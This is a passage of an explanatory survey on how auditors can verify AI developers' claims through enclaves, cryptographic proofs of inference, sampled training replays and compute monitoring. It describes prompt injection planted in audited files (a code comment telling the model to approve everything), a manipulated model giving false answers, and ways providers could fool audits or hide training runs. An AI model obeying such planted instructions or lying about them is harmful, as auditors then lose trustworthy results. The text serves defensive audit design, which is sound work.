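The two sides can also write a plan that lists the data each will supply, every program and instruction the enclave will run, and exactly what it will release. The enclave starts only after both have signed the plan. Suppose a company has agreed not to train on its models' chains of thought. The plan could have a model check the training records each week and release one bit, yes or no. If an ordinary program restricts the output, even a manipulated model cannot release more than one bit per check, so a year of weekly checks would reveal at most 52 bits.

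The model may also be wrong. It might report that some records mention a politician when the name belongs to an internal product. The company could then appeal by proposing a second question, such as whether other documents use the name for a product. The enclave would answer it under rules that both sides had signed. The company could also correct a typing error in the data and ask for a new check. The enclave would record every appeal in a public log to discourage the company from trying repeated changes until one passes.

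Appeals are much better at correcting false alarms than missed violations, because a company has reason to challenge only the mistakes that hurt it. The auditor, meanwhile, cannot see the records that would reveal a missed violation. Auditors could reduce this problem by planting known violations among the records and checking that the model finds them, much as they use canaries in black-box audits.

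A public prototype runs such plans on real enclave hardware, but nobody has yet tested it against a determined attacker. It is a demonstration in which anyone can sign in as either side and see that side's data.

### When the private material contains instructions

A company being audited can hide instructions in the files the model will read, such as a code comment telling the model to ignore errors and approve everything. Attestation does not prevent this, because the approved model did read the files and produce the answer.

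Because Agentic Witnessing hashes the files, the owner has to plant any such instructions before the audit starts. Once the model reads the file, the signed record contains evidence of the attempt. Rowstron expects the threat of legal action to deter cheating. But the detailed record is encrypted so that only the owner can read it, and the outside party would have to suspect something before demanding it. The outside party can also ask the model whether it has seen any planted instructions, although a model that has obeyed them may give a false answer. All 21 codebases came from researchers who had no reason to deceive the system, so the tests provide little evidence about this danger.

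Bicakci proposes cleaning documents before the model reads them. Software removes invisible characters and hidden text, flags phrases that look like commands, and records what it found. The enclave's signed result includes hashes of the original and cleaned versions, so an auditor can check whether the cleaning removed anything important. This works best against hidden text, because a persuasive sentence in plain view is much harder to distinguish from legitimate content.

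If the model in the enclave is public, the company can also test planted instructions on its own copy until it finds wording that works. Listing several models in the plan and choosing one at random for each audit could make this harder. Each side could also add its own secret filter to detect planted instructions, as long as the filter could release only a warning.

### Did anything happen outside the enclave?

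An enclave can prove that a check ran, but proving that nothing else happened is much harder. In the weekly check on training records, the enclave can show that it examined the records it received and found no violation. The company could still have trained on chains of thought in another data centre and left those records out, and the enclave would have signed the same answer.

To reduce this risk, someone has to connect the enclave to the company's real systems and confirm that all relevant data passes through it. A human auditor could do this during a visit, then return periodically to check that the connection is still in place and that no new system bypasses it. Between visits, the enclave could repeat the agreed check without anyone reading the data. The enclave would not detect a new data centre that was not connected to it, so some proposals monitor computing across whole sites.

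### When the provider owns the machine

What an enclave audit can prove depends on the machine's owner being unable to break into the enclave. Trask and colleagues write that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break in. Attacks published in 2025 suggest that someone with physical access to the machine may not need the manufacturer's help.

Three of these attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, use a small device fitted between a server's memory and its motherboard. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the way current enclaves encrypt memory, in which the same data at the same address produces the same encrypted text until the key changes. The equipment for WireTap cost less than $1,000, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, and the equipment for TEE.fail cost about the same.

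TEE.fail is the most serious of the three for AI audits because it works on newer hardware. Its researchers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), extracted secret attestation keys from some fully updated machines with trusted status. Someone with such a key can sign a report for a program that is not running in an enclave. The researchers used extracted keys this way to defeat Nvidia's GPU protection. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that the attacker must also compromise the core of the operating system, but a provider that owns the machine already controls that.

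An attacker does not always need physical access to the chip. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's Milan generation of server chips that extracts the secret from which a chip derives its signing keys. Because these keys depend on the firmware version, an auditor can normally use a chip's signature to tell that it is up to date. Someone who has the secret should be able to produce a signature for a version that the chip is not running.

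Intel and AMD published advisories about TEE.fail, SecurityWeek reports. Both companies regard such physical attacks as outside what their enclaves are designed to withstand. For other flaws, *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) notes that both have released fixes for known variants, though undiscovered ones may remain. *TEE Anchor* considers a hardware fix for the memory attacks unrealistic as of 2026 because it would require changing the processor's encryption engine.

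The manufacturers' position is reasonable for their usual customers, who rent machines from a large cloud company and mainly want protection from its software and staff. But in an AI audit such as the 3 March case, the provider may own the machine and has a strong interest in the score. If it extracted a key, it could read the auditor's questions or sign a false result, and the auditor's checks would all still pass.

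Google supplied both the model and the machines in its pilot. The company seems unlikely to tamper with servers in its own data centres to read benchmark prompts, since it would gain little and discovery would be very embarrassing. The pilot therefore gives good protection against accidental leaks and casual misuse. The same arrangement would be much weaker evidence if a licence to release a model depended on the result. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 ways of governing AI systems in use and found none adequate when a highly capable state runs the system.

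The auditor could get better protection by placing the machine where the provider cannot reach it, such as at a cloud company that both sides trust. WireTap similarly recommends that networks relying on enclaves should not trust machines run by just anyone. The provider would then have to worry about the cloud company's staff stealing its weights. Cryptographic proofs don't need trusted hardware, but they require far more computation.

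Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' enclaves. If the auditor requires the results to match, a provider would have to break every enclave to forge them. But each enclave would hold a copy of the weights and the test questions, so breaking any one would be enough to steal both.

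## Can a cryptographic proof replace access to the weights?

An enclave's evidence depends on hardware that the provider may own and be able to break into. A cryptographic proof avoids this problem because the auditor can check it on any computer. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, then attaches a proof to each answer showing that the answer follows from the prompt and the committed weights. Unlike with replay, the auditor doesn't need a trusted copy of the model.

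The claim should also cover the random seed. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) derives the seed from a number the customer supplies, so the provider cannot try different seeds until it gets an answer it likes. If the provider repeated the 3 March evaluation and proved all 1,000 answers this way, the auditor would know that one fixed set of weights had produced them.

### How a proof works

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the tools that most of these systems share. The process has four steps:

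1. The provider commits to its weights. The commitment is a short value like a hash, but it also lets the provider prove facts about the hidden numbers later.
2. The provider and the auditor agree on a version of the model written entirely in whole-number arithmetic. Operations that are hard to write this way become lookups in a table of permitted inputs and outputs.
3. The provider runs the model, commits to the intermediate values, and proves that they satisfy every equation and match the tables.
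4. The auditor checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

Much of the third step is showing that very long sums are correct, because a language model mostly multiplies and adds. The usual tool is the *sumcheck protocol*. Suppose the provider has committed to a hidden grid of four numbers, with 3 and 5 in row 0 and 2 and 4 in row 1, and claims that they add up to 14. The provider sends the formula 8 − 2*z* for the total of row *z*, which gives 8 for row 0 and 6 for row 1. The auditor checks that 8 + 6 = 14, then picks a random number, say 10, and substitutes it for *z*, which gives −12.

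The provider must now show that row 10 would add up to −12 if each column continued in a straight line. The columns would reach −7 and −5 in that row, so the claim is true. Another round reduces the row to a single number, which the auditor checks against the commitment.

If the provider had claimed a total of 15, it would have had to send a different formula. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the auditor's random number would almost certainly leave the provider defending another false claim, which the final check would expose. Solberg's system picks these random numbers from about 2^124 possibilities. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds.

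The arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number, as a clock does at 12. On a clock, 15 and 3 are the same, so a wrong total could pass as a correct one. Solberg's prime is only about 2.1 billion, which makes the proofs faster but means the system must also prove that no quantity is large enough to wrap.

### Who learns what?

Like most of this research, *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the model's architecture is public and only its weights are secret. The auditor sees the prompt, the answer and the commitment. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that can also hide the prompt from the auditor. But the provider always sees the prompt, so a proof, unlike an enclave, cannot keep an auditor's test questions secret from the provider.

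Some proofs do not hide the weights. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. Solberg therefore intends the current version of Sable for open-weight models. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the weights, but one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs.

### What proofs cost

In 2024, zkLLM took about 13 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. ZKTorch, from 2025, combines the proofs of a model's parts into one proof. Xia and colleagues tested ZKTorch on only one block of a model, so the test doesn't measure the proving time for a whole model.

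Sanjaya and colleagues measured how much longer it takes to prove a model's response than to compute it. On a machine with 192 processor cores, an earlier system, zkGPT, needed 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens from GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Computing the response took less than a tenth of a second, so the proof took about 1,600 times as long. Using more than 16 cores hardly helped, because memory could not supply data fast enough. Sanjaya and colleagues split the proof into parts that share commitments at their boundaries. Proving the parts in parallel made proving up to 6.84 times faster, and proving them one after another cut peak memory by a factor of up to 8.1.

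Wang also splits the proof by layer, but measured complete blocks only up to a sixth of GPT-2's width. Wang projects that proving GPT-2's 12 layers in sequence would take about 14 minutes with a GPU.

Systems from the second half of 2026 are much faster:

| System | Parameters | Reported speed | Seconds per token | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | 0.39 | One A100 GPU |
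| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 0.023 | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
| Attestable | 31 billion | 53 tokens per second | 0.019 | One H100 GPU |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 111 tokens per second | 0.009 | One H100 GPU |

Xia and colleagues warn that such figures are not directly comparable, because the systems differ in hardware, security level and text length. Short texts look especially slow to prove per token. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving 32 tokens took only about 1.8 times as long as proving four. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company Attestable calls its figures early results and limits texts to 16,000 tokens.

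By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the next token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens, whereas a Sable proof covers every token of a reply and the point where the reply stops.

Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, and the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Proving 1,000 such requests would cost about $64 and keep one GPU busy for 26 hours. This is affordable for an evaluation like the one on 3 March, at least with a 32-billion-parameter model. Proving every answer a company gave to the public would be far too expensive.

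### Proving random parts of a computation

One way to save money is to prove only part of each computation. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, divide the record of a run into chunks, most of which cover part of one layer, and proceed as follows:

1. The provider runs the model and commits to all the values that pass from one chunk to the next.
2. Once those commitments are fixed, a random draw selects some of the chunks.
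3. The provider proves the selected chunks, plus the first and last ones, which connect the computation to the prompt and the answer.
4. The auditor can ask for more chunks later, if the provider has kept the record.

They tested this on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, which they divided into 47 chunks. The first and last chunks are always proved, so the random draw is from the other 45. The times below include making the commitments but not running the model.

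| Random chunks proved | Time | Share of full time | Chance of catching one bad chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5 seconds | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | 159.1 seconds | 13% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 276.8 seconds | 22% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 324.7 seconds | 26% | 22.2% |
| All 45 | 1,256.1 seconds | 100% | 100% |

Five chunks chosen at random from the 45 have an 11.1% chance (5/45) of including one particular bad chunk. Proving time does not rise in proportion to the number of chunks because some take longer to prove than others, and each row is a single measurement of a different selection.

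The value of an 11% chance depends on how the provider cheats. Running a different model would spoil most of the chunks, so almost any sample would catch it. Changing a single answer may spoil far fewer. A provider could run the real model almost to the end, replace the intermediate values with ones that lead to a refusal, and finish the calculation honestly. Lim and Yong treat a single bad chunk as the worst case, though they do not claim that one is enough for every such change.

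If the same fault recurs, repeated audits raise the chance of catching it by the same formula as opening more transcripts. If each audit has an 11.1% chance of catching the fault, six audits have about a 50% chance and 26 have a 95% chance. If the provider had changed ten of the 1,000 answers, with one bad chunk in each, and the auditor sampled every answer separately, the chance of catching at least one would be about 69%.

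This calculation assumes that each audit has its own random draw and that the provider can't avoid detection by refusing to prove a chunk that would expose it. Lim and Yong can pack twelve short requests into one proof, which takes 182 seconds instead of roughly 1,190. But all twelve share one draw, so the auditor gets one chance to catch the provider instead of twelve.

The provider must also be unable to influence which chunks are drawn. Proof systems often generate random numbers by hashing the provider's commitments, which lets anyone check the proof later. A dishonest provider could then alter a commitment slightly and draw again until the sample missed the bad chunks. In a test on GPT-2 with two bad chunks and five drawn at random, this took 1.64 attempts on average, at 12.5 milliseconds each. The auditor should therefore supply a random number after receiving the commitments, and accept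 only one set of commitments per request.

Lim and Yong also ran the method once on Llama 2 70B, using a computer with 2 terabytes of memory and no GPU. They committed to all 163 chunks and proved five of them, three of them chosen at random, in 21 minutes. Checking the 4.3-megabyte proof took 46 seconds and did not require the weights. The chance of catching one bad chunk was 3/161, or 1.9%, so reaching 95% would take 160 independent audits. Running the model in whole-number arithmetic took another 13.5 hours, although the text was at most eight tokens long.

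The run shows that a sampled proof is possible for a model of this size, but not yet that it is practical. Sable's full proof of a model about half as large took 92.5 seconds for a far longer text, so faster proof systems may help auditors more than sampling. Lim and Yong also used test parameters that could allow whoever generated them to forge proofs, so a real service would have to generate its parameters in a way others could trust.

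### Proving random requests

An auditor can instead choose whole requests at random. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) has the auditor pose as an ordinary user. The provider returns a commitment to the model's logits with every answer. After receiving an answer, the auditor reveals who they are and demands a proof for it. The proof compares the logits with those of the committed model at full precision. Small differences are normal, but many large ones suggest that the provider ran a cheaper model.

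A single answer often reveals little about which model produced it. The test caught between 1.3% and 10.3% of answers from versions compressed to 8 bits, and between 42% and 99% of answers from smaller models. Guo and colleagues calculate that about 3,000 audited requests are enough for a 95% chance of catching a provider that cheats on 10% of requests, even if the test detects only 1% of the bad answers. If the provider cheated on 1% of requests, the same number of audits would have about a 26% chance of catching it.

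Honest providers would lose at most about 1% of their speed, since they would rarely have to prove anything. But the prototype ran the check in an enclave on an ordinary processor instead of using a cryptographic proof, and the check took 400 to 900 times as long as producing the answer on a GPU. Guo and colleagues also assume that the provider cheats to save money and cannot recognise the auditor. Neither assumption fits the 3 March case, where the provider wants a good score and can recognise the auditor because the model has no ordinary users.

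Lim and Yong's timings let auditors compare the two kinds of sampling. Suppose an auditor of TinyLlama has 22% of the computing time needed to prove everything. They could check proofs for five random chunks of every request, or for every chunk of 22% of the requests. If a dishonest answer contains one bad chunk, sampling chunks catches it 11% of the time and sampling requests catches it 22% of the time. With two bad chunks the methods are about equal, and with three or more, sampling chunks is better. Sampling requests is therefore safer against small changes to individual answers.

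### Are the committed weights the right ones?

A commitment identifies a set of weights, and the provider chooses which weights to commit to. To show that the public gets the model that was evaluated, the provider would have to prove that some of its public answers were computed with the same committed weights. The proof would also have to cover any hidden instructions and filters, because these can change the answers without changing the weights.

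The committed weights may not form the kind of model that the provider describes. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a provider can pad a small model with weights that don't change its answers, giving it the architecture of a large one. Proofs of the padded model's answers are still valid. In an experiment, the provider claimed a model with twice as many layers and twice the width of the one it ran. It served answers at the small model's speed, while a real model of the claimed size took 2.4 to 3.1 times as long.

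The attack works only if the weights are secret. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper but doubted that providers would have much reason to use the attack, because users judge a model by its answers. A large exaggeration might be noticeable, and a small one would save little money. Gong and colleagues reply that small savings add up in a large service. The attack hardly matters for the 3 March claim, because a padded model that refuses 998 of 1,000 requests still refuses them. It matters more when a customer pays for a model of a certain size. Proving that no weights are zero would not solve the problem, because a provider could pad the model in other ways.

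Proofs also do not replace white-box access, because an auditor who has only proofs cannot train the model further or study its internals.

### Did rounding change the model?

Most of these proofs apply to a copy of the model converted to whole numbers, and the conversion changes the model's behaviour slightly. Solberg compared the original and converted versions of Qwen2.5-32B on ordinary text and found that they had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. Lim and Yong found about 85% agreement for TinyLlama. Their first conversion kept too little precision in the values passed between layers, so the model produced nonsense, though a proof of that output could still have been valid.

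A converted model that disagrees with the original on one token in seven may perform no worse. On two other Qwen models, Solberg's conversion changed knowledge and mathematics test scores by less than two percentage points. But the conversion could affect refusals more than test scores, so the auditor should evaluate the converted model itself. If the provider serves the original to the public, the auditor also needs to compare the two versions' refusal rates.

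The conversion also makes it hard to prove old answers. The provider presumably ran its model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic on 3 March, and a whole-number copy would probably give different wording in many of the 1,000 transcripts. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proofs for models running on ordinary software, which check that each operation's result is within the error that rounding could cause. These tolerances need care because deviations that are acceptable at each layer can together steer the final result. Lim and Yong cite work by Or Zamir, who built networks in which this happens.

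### Were the other requests treated alike?

A proof covers one answer, so a provider that knows in advance which requests will need proofs can use the committed model for those and a cheaper or less careful one for the rest. Guo and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring a commitment with every answer before the provider learns which ones the auditor will check.

Like replay, a proof takes the input as given, so it would not reveal that the provider had changed a tool's output before the model read it.

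In a repeat of the 3 March evaluation, the auditor could supply the requests and seeds and demand a proof for each one, so the provider could not drop the answers it disliked. But if the provider saw the requests before committing to the weights, it could try them on several versions of the model and commit to the one that refused most often. All 1,000 proofs would be valid, and none would reveal the earlier trials. The auditor should therefore get the provider's commitment to the weights before sending any requests.

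## Can a training run be checked without disclosing its data and weights?

Replay, enclaves and proofs can link an answer to a set of weights but do not show how the provider produced those weights. Suppose the provider in the 3 March case also claims that its model contains little information about biological weapons because the company excluded papers on dangerous viruses from the training data. To check this, an auditor has to verify the training run, but the provider does not want to disclose the data or the weights.

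### Why training is harder to check than an answer

A model learns in *steps*. At each step, the training program gives the model a batch of data, measures its error (the *loss*), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Even a small language model can take tens of thousands of steps. An auditor could repeat them all, but *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government doing this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

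Repeating the full run might not settle the question either, because rounding differences usually produce slightly different weights even when both runs follow the same procedure. As Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) note in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, comparing hashes of the weights therefore does not show whether the provider followed its stated procedure.

The finished weights are also consistent with many possible training histories, and some false ones are easy to invent. For example, a provider could claim that training began from weights that were already finished. Testing the model's behaviour would not rule out such a false claim. *OVIG* (2026) warns that a provider can skip work or make small targeted changes and the model may still perform as well as expected.

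### Repeating random parts of the run

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed a check that takes less computing, originally to settle who had trained a model. The provider records the training settings, the weights at intervals, and the data used in each interval. Choi and colleagues adapted this into *Proof-of-Training-Data*, which tests whether the claimed data produced the weights. This is harder because a provider with something to hide may be willing to use more computing than the original run took, whereas Proof-of-Learning only has to stop forgeries that take less.

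The check works roughly as follows:

1. The provider commits to the training code, the settings, the starting weights and the order of the data.
2. During training, it saves a *checkpoint* at the end of each segment and sends the auditor a hash of it.
3. Once the provider has committed to the whole run, the auditor picks segments at random.
4. A trusted machine loads the checkpoint at the start of each chosen segment, repeats the training, and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end.

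A checkpoint has to contain more than the weights. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also saves the running averages that guide each adjustment to the weights, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data. Without these, rerunning even an honestly trained segment might give a different result. Saving all this takes a lot of storage, so *SciCheck* (2026) has the provider commit after each pass through the data, then keep the segments drawn for checking and delete the rest.

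To allow for rounding, Choi and colleagues divide the distance between the repeat's final weights and the recorded checkpoint by the distance the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved by 10 units and the repeat ends 0.1 units from the checkpoint, the error is 1%. The auditor accepts errors below a threshold that repeats of honestly reported training can meet.

Suppose a run has 1,000 segments. The usual sampling rule, adjusted for never drawing the same segment twice, gives these chances of picking at least one false segment:

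| False segments | Auditor checks 100 | Auditor checks 300 | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 950 |
| 5 | 41% | 83% | 450 |
| 50 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 57 |

If the provider secretly used virus papers in five segments, the auditor would have to repeat almost half of the run to have a 95% chance of checking at least one of those segments. The papers would affect all the later weights too, but later segments that were trained honestly would still pass, because each repeat starts from the recorded checkpoint.

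Auditors can sometimes improve on uniform sampling. Xia and colleagues had the provider report the loss and the size of the weight change at every step, then sampled unusual steps more heavily. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, the steps flagged as unusual included 9 of 15 with a wrong learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each weight change), but only 1 of 15 where the provider had skipped the update. On a smaller model, the method cut audit time by 49% and 67% compared with uniform sampling in two tests with wrong learning rates, but took 38% longer when none of the skipped updates looked unusual. The researchers knew which steps were false when they decided how many to check, and a real auditor would not.

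### How a false history could pass

A provider can also try to construct a false history in which every segment repeats correctly. Choi and colleagues describe two known approaches: choosing starting weights close to the finished ones, and designing or reordering the data so that training moves the weights where the provider wants. Their defence is to make the provider derive the starting weights and the data order from a random seed that it fixes in advance and cannot choose freely.

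A provider could also join parts of two genuine runs. Only the segment at the join would be false, so random checks would probably miss it. Auditors therefore need a test that uses little enough compute to run on every segment.

Choi and colleagues found one in the way models briefly memorise what they have just seen. They measure memorisation as

(average loss on data kept out of training) − (loss on the data being tested).

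The score is the model's loss on unseen text minus its loss on the latest training text, so losses of 3.2 and 3.0 give a score of 0.2. In experiments with GPT-2, the average score was highest at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on the data, then fell. At a false join in the reported training run, the model would lack the expected high score on the data it had supposedly just trained on.

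An auditor can use the same effect to estimate an upper limit on how much of the claimed data the provider skipped. The auditor measures how much the model's memorisation of each text rose during a segment of training. Skipped texts should score like unseen texts, a tenth of which fall, by definition, in the lowest tenth of unseen scores. If only 2% of the claimed training texts score that low, the provider probably skipped no more than about 20% of them (0.02/0.10). Choi and colleagues report that their methods can add as little as 1.3% to the computation used in the original run.

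*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines random data order and memorisation tests with further constraints. An auditor could replace part of the data or the training method and see whether the result changes as expected. The auditor could also check whether the model improved at a normal rate during training. Each constraint makes forgery harder, but the researchers say it is unclear which ones would be enough.

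Some reinforcement learning does not fit these constraints because the model generates new training data as it learns, so nobody can fix a random order for the data beforehand. A dishonest provider could also write "training" code that copies in finished weights hidden in the data. Rerunning this code would produce the same weights every time, so the auditor also has to inspect the code.

Choi and colleagues accept that an efficient check will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) consider this a serious gap, because a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor. It is also a problem for the claim about virus papers, since the check could easily miss a few of them among millions of documents.

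### Can an auditor repeat training exactly?

Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn closed this gap by making training exactly repeatable on different hardware. They fixed the order of every sum and made the order of the data independent of the number of GPUs. Anyone can repeat a step of OPEN-1B's training on an ordinary computer and get the same result to the last bit, so even one changed document should show up in the step that used it.

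The OPEN-1B run took 80,957 steps and 29.5 days on 48 GPUs. One person could not repeat all of it on a single machine, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check different steps. Making the run exactly repeatable made training about five times as expensive as with standard optimised software. Gensyn could therefore afford to train on only about a tenth of the data used for a comparable model, and OPEN-1B performed worse than that model on benchmarks.

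Gensyn published all the data and weights, which the provider in the virus example refuses to do. Xia and colleagues exactly repeated 2,100 training steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, but their auditor also sees the data and checkpoints. Their test used a low-compute form of *fine-tuning*, or further training of an existing model, that changes only a small set of added weights.

### Repeating segments in private

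The auditor can keep the data and weights secret by having segments of the training run repeated on a machine that reveals only whether the results match the original. Baker and colleagues suggest using an enclave or a small computing cluster that both sides physically secure.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, built an enclave system called AFTUNE for customers that pay a provider to fine-tune its secret model on their data. The provider keeps the weights. A large model may not fit in an enclave, so AFTUNE divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few steps. The provider trains on ordinary GPUs, saves the values at the edges of each block, and sends hashes of those values to the customer. The customer later chooses blocks for an enclave to recompute.

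On models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, keeping these records slowed training by 11% to 36%. The records took 131 to 304 gigabytes of storage per 2,048 training examples. Recomputing one block in the enclave took between 21 seconds and about two minutes without a GPU.

The calculated chance of catching a dishonest provider depends on how many blocks the cheating affects. These figures are for Llama 3.1 8B with blocks of four layers and eight steps:

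| What the provider did | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped 25% of steps | 5% of all blocks | 87.3% |
| Replaced 10% of the data | 20% of all blocks | 35.9% |
| Replaced 10% of the data | 10% of the blocks that take in data | 97.8% |
| Altered 10% of the weights at one step | 50% of all blocks | 50.0% |

The last change may affect only one block, so an auditor who checks half the blocks has an even chance of finding it. Jin and colleagues also tested whether a provider could hide harmful changes to the weights within the tolerance for rounding. The changes needed were much larger than the rounding errors in training.

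AFTUNE hides the weights from the customer, but the customer already has the data. To check the virus claim, the enclave would also have to search the provider's private data for banned papers, then repeat the training on that same data. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes another method, intended to show that particular data was not used. Earlier statistical methods could usually show only that it was.

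### Certifying the finished model instead

Cryptographic proofs could avoid the need for a trusted machine, but proving every training step is very slow. Kaizen, a system from 2024, takes about 15 minutes to prove one step for an image model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving as many steps as OPEN-1B took would require about 2.3 years, even for a model that small.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore proves a claim about the finished model instead of its training. The provider commits to the weights before the auditor chooses some test texts. The provider then runs the model on them once and proves that it achieved a certain loss or another agreed score. The auditor sees the texts and the score but not the weights or the training data.

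Liang and colleagues estimate that generating a proof for 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. Committing to one of the smaller models takes another 138 to 206 seconds, but the provider has to do this only once. The estimates are sums of separate measurements of the main operations, made with synthetic numbers, not timings of a complete proof for a trained model.

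The computation needed to produce the certificate does not depend on how long training took, because the certificate does not cover the training. In effect, zkLLMPoT is a proof of inference on texts the auditor chose. It does not show which training steps the provider took, what data they used, or even whether the provider trained the model. Liang and colleagues warn against reading the certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or origin.

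To check the virus claim, the auditor could choose the banned papers as test texts. An unusually low loss would suggest that the model had trained on them. A normal loss would be weaker evidence that it had not trained on them, because the model might have forgotten their wording or learned the same facts from other papers.

### Did an undeclared run take place?

A provider could show the auditor a genuine training run while training another model elsewhere in the same facility. To detect the second run, the auditor has to account for all the computing done there.

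Suppose a data centre has 10,000 AI chips available for 30 days, or 300,000 chip-days. If the auditor confirms declared work worth 285,000 chip-days, 15,000 are unaccounted for. That could be idle time, or 500 chips may have been used for a secret model all month.

Measuring how much work the chips did is difficult. Baker and colleagues note that chips may use anywhere from under 1% to around 90% of their capacity, and electricity use does not translate simply into computation. A provider could also hide a secret job by exaggerating its declared work, for example by reporting the same job twice. The auditor therefore needs to check what each declared job was and how much computing it actually used.

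Electricity use can still reveal whether a facility is training a model. When many chips train a model together, they repeat the same cycle of work, which creates a rhythm in the facility's power consumption. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to track this rhythm even when its speed drifts. In simulations where the operator declared that it was only answering users and did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. This required at least two power readings per second.

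The researchers then simulated eight ways of hiding a run. Only drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle succeeded. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, training this way took 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same loss. The results are promising for a simple meter but need confirmation in a real data centre.

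### Recording everything that enters and leaves

Cankaya (2026), in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from August, describes a more ambitious system for rival countries such as the United States and China. It assumes that neither side trusts the other's chips, so it does not rely on enclaves. The process has five main steps:

1. Inspectors check the wiring and guard the building. Sensors look for radio or sound signals that could carry data out secretly.
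2. Devices called *network taps* copy the traffic entering and leaving each group of AI chips. They hash it and send only the hashes to the auditor.
3. The provider keeps the original data and lists the jobs that produced it.
4. The auditor picks hashes at random, and the provider puts the matching data into an isolated computer system on site.
5. Computers supplied by the provider, the auditor and a third party each repeat the work. They release a short result only if they agree.

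To check that the taps are not leaking secrets, the provider receives a copy of everything they send out and recalculates the hashes. Each side can also repeat the work on a fast chip it does not trust, as long as a simpler trusted device withholds the recorded answer from the chip and compares it with the chip's result.

The taps should make a hidden run hard to use, because its results have to leave the chips. If the declared jobs cannot reproduce some of the outgoing traffic, the auditor has a reason to investigate. The auditor could also fill the chips' memory with random data and request randomly chosen pieces at short notice. A machine that still held a secret model in memory would not have room for all the data, and fetching a missing piece from elsewhere should take measurably longer.

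Random sampling reduces how much an auditor has to check, but it can miss cheating. If 3,000 randomly chosen records all pass, the auditor can rule out a violation rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence, however large the facility is. In Cankaya's example facility, which has 200,000 chips and handles about 17 billion requests a day, a 0.1% violation rate would still be about 17 million requests a day.

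Nobody has built the complete system. Its parts are at different stages:

| Part | Progress by August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying network traffic | Commercial equipment exists, and stock exchanges use it |
| Hashing the traffic at full speed | Researchers have designs, but Cankaya knows of no commercial product |
| Repeating a model's work exactly | A slow prototype can do this for answers from a small model |
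| Using response times to tell which server holds data | Cankaya knows of no demonstration |
| Isolated system for checking the data | A design, with simpler precedents in nuclear arms control |

Methods for checking training are less ready than methods for checking how a model answers requests. To monitor a large training run, the auditor would have to treat the whole cluster as one unit or tap the much faster connections between its chips. One commenter on the draft argued that a single unpredictable component in the software would prevent a computation from being repeated exactly, and that operators would move serious work to unmonitored machines to avoid the extra cost. Cankaya replied that exact repetition is already normal for answering requests, but treats training as a separate problem. Until that problem is solved, Cankaya suggests relying on audits of finished models.

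The system also covers only the data centres the auditor knows about. Another commenter said the system would need a reliable way to track chips, and Cankaya agreed but left this outside the design. Baker and colleagues would look for hidden sites partly through whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology and could start before most of the hardware is ready. How well they work depends on how many people know about a secret run and how loyal those people are to the provider.

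## What access do laws and agreements give auditors?

Most of the checks described so far need the provider's cooperation, which a law can compel. In the 3 March case, a duty to publish would give the public the provider's result and perhaps its method. A duty to keep records would prohibit the provider from deleting the 1,000 transcripts. Only a right to inspect would let an outsider read them or test the model. The European Union has gone much further than California or New York in granting such rights.

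### What the European Commission can demand

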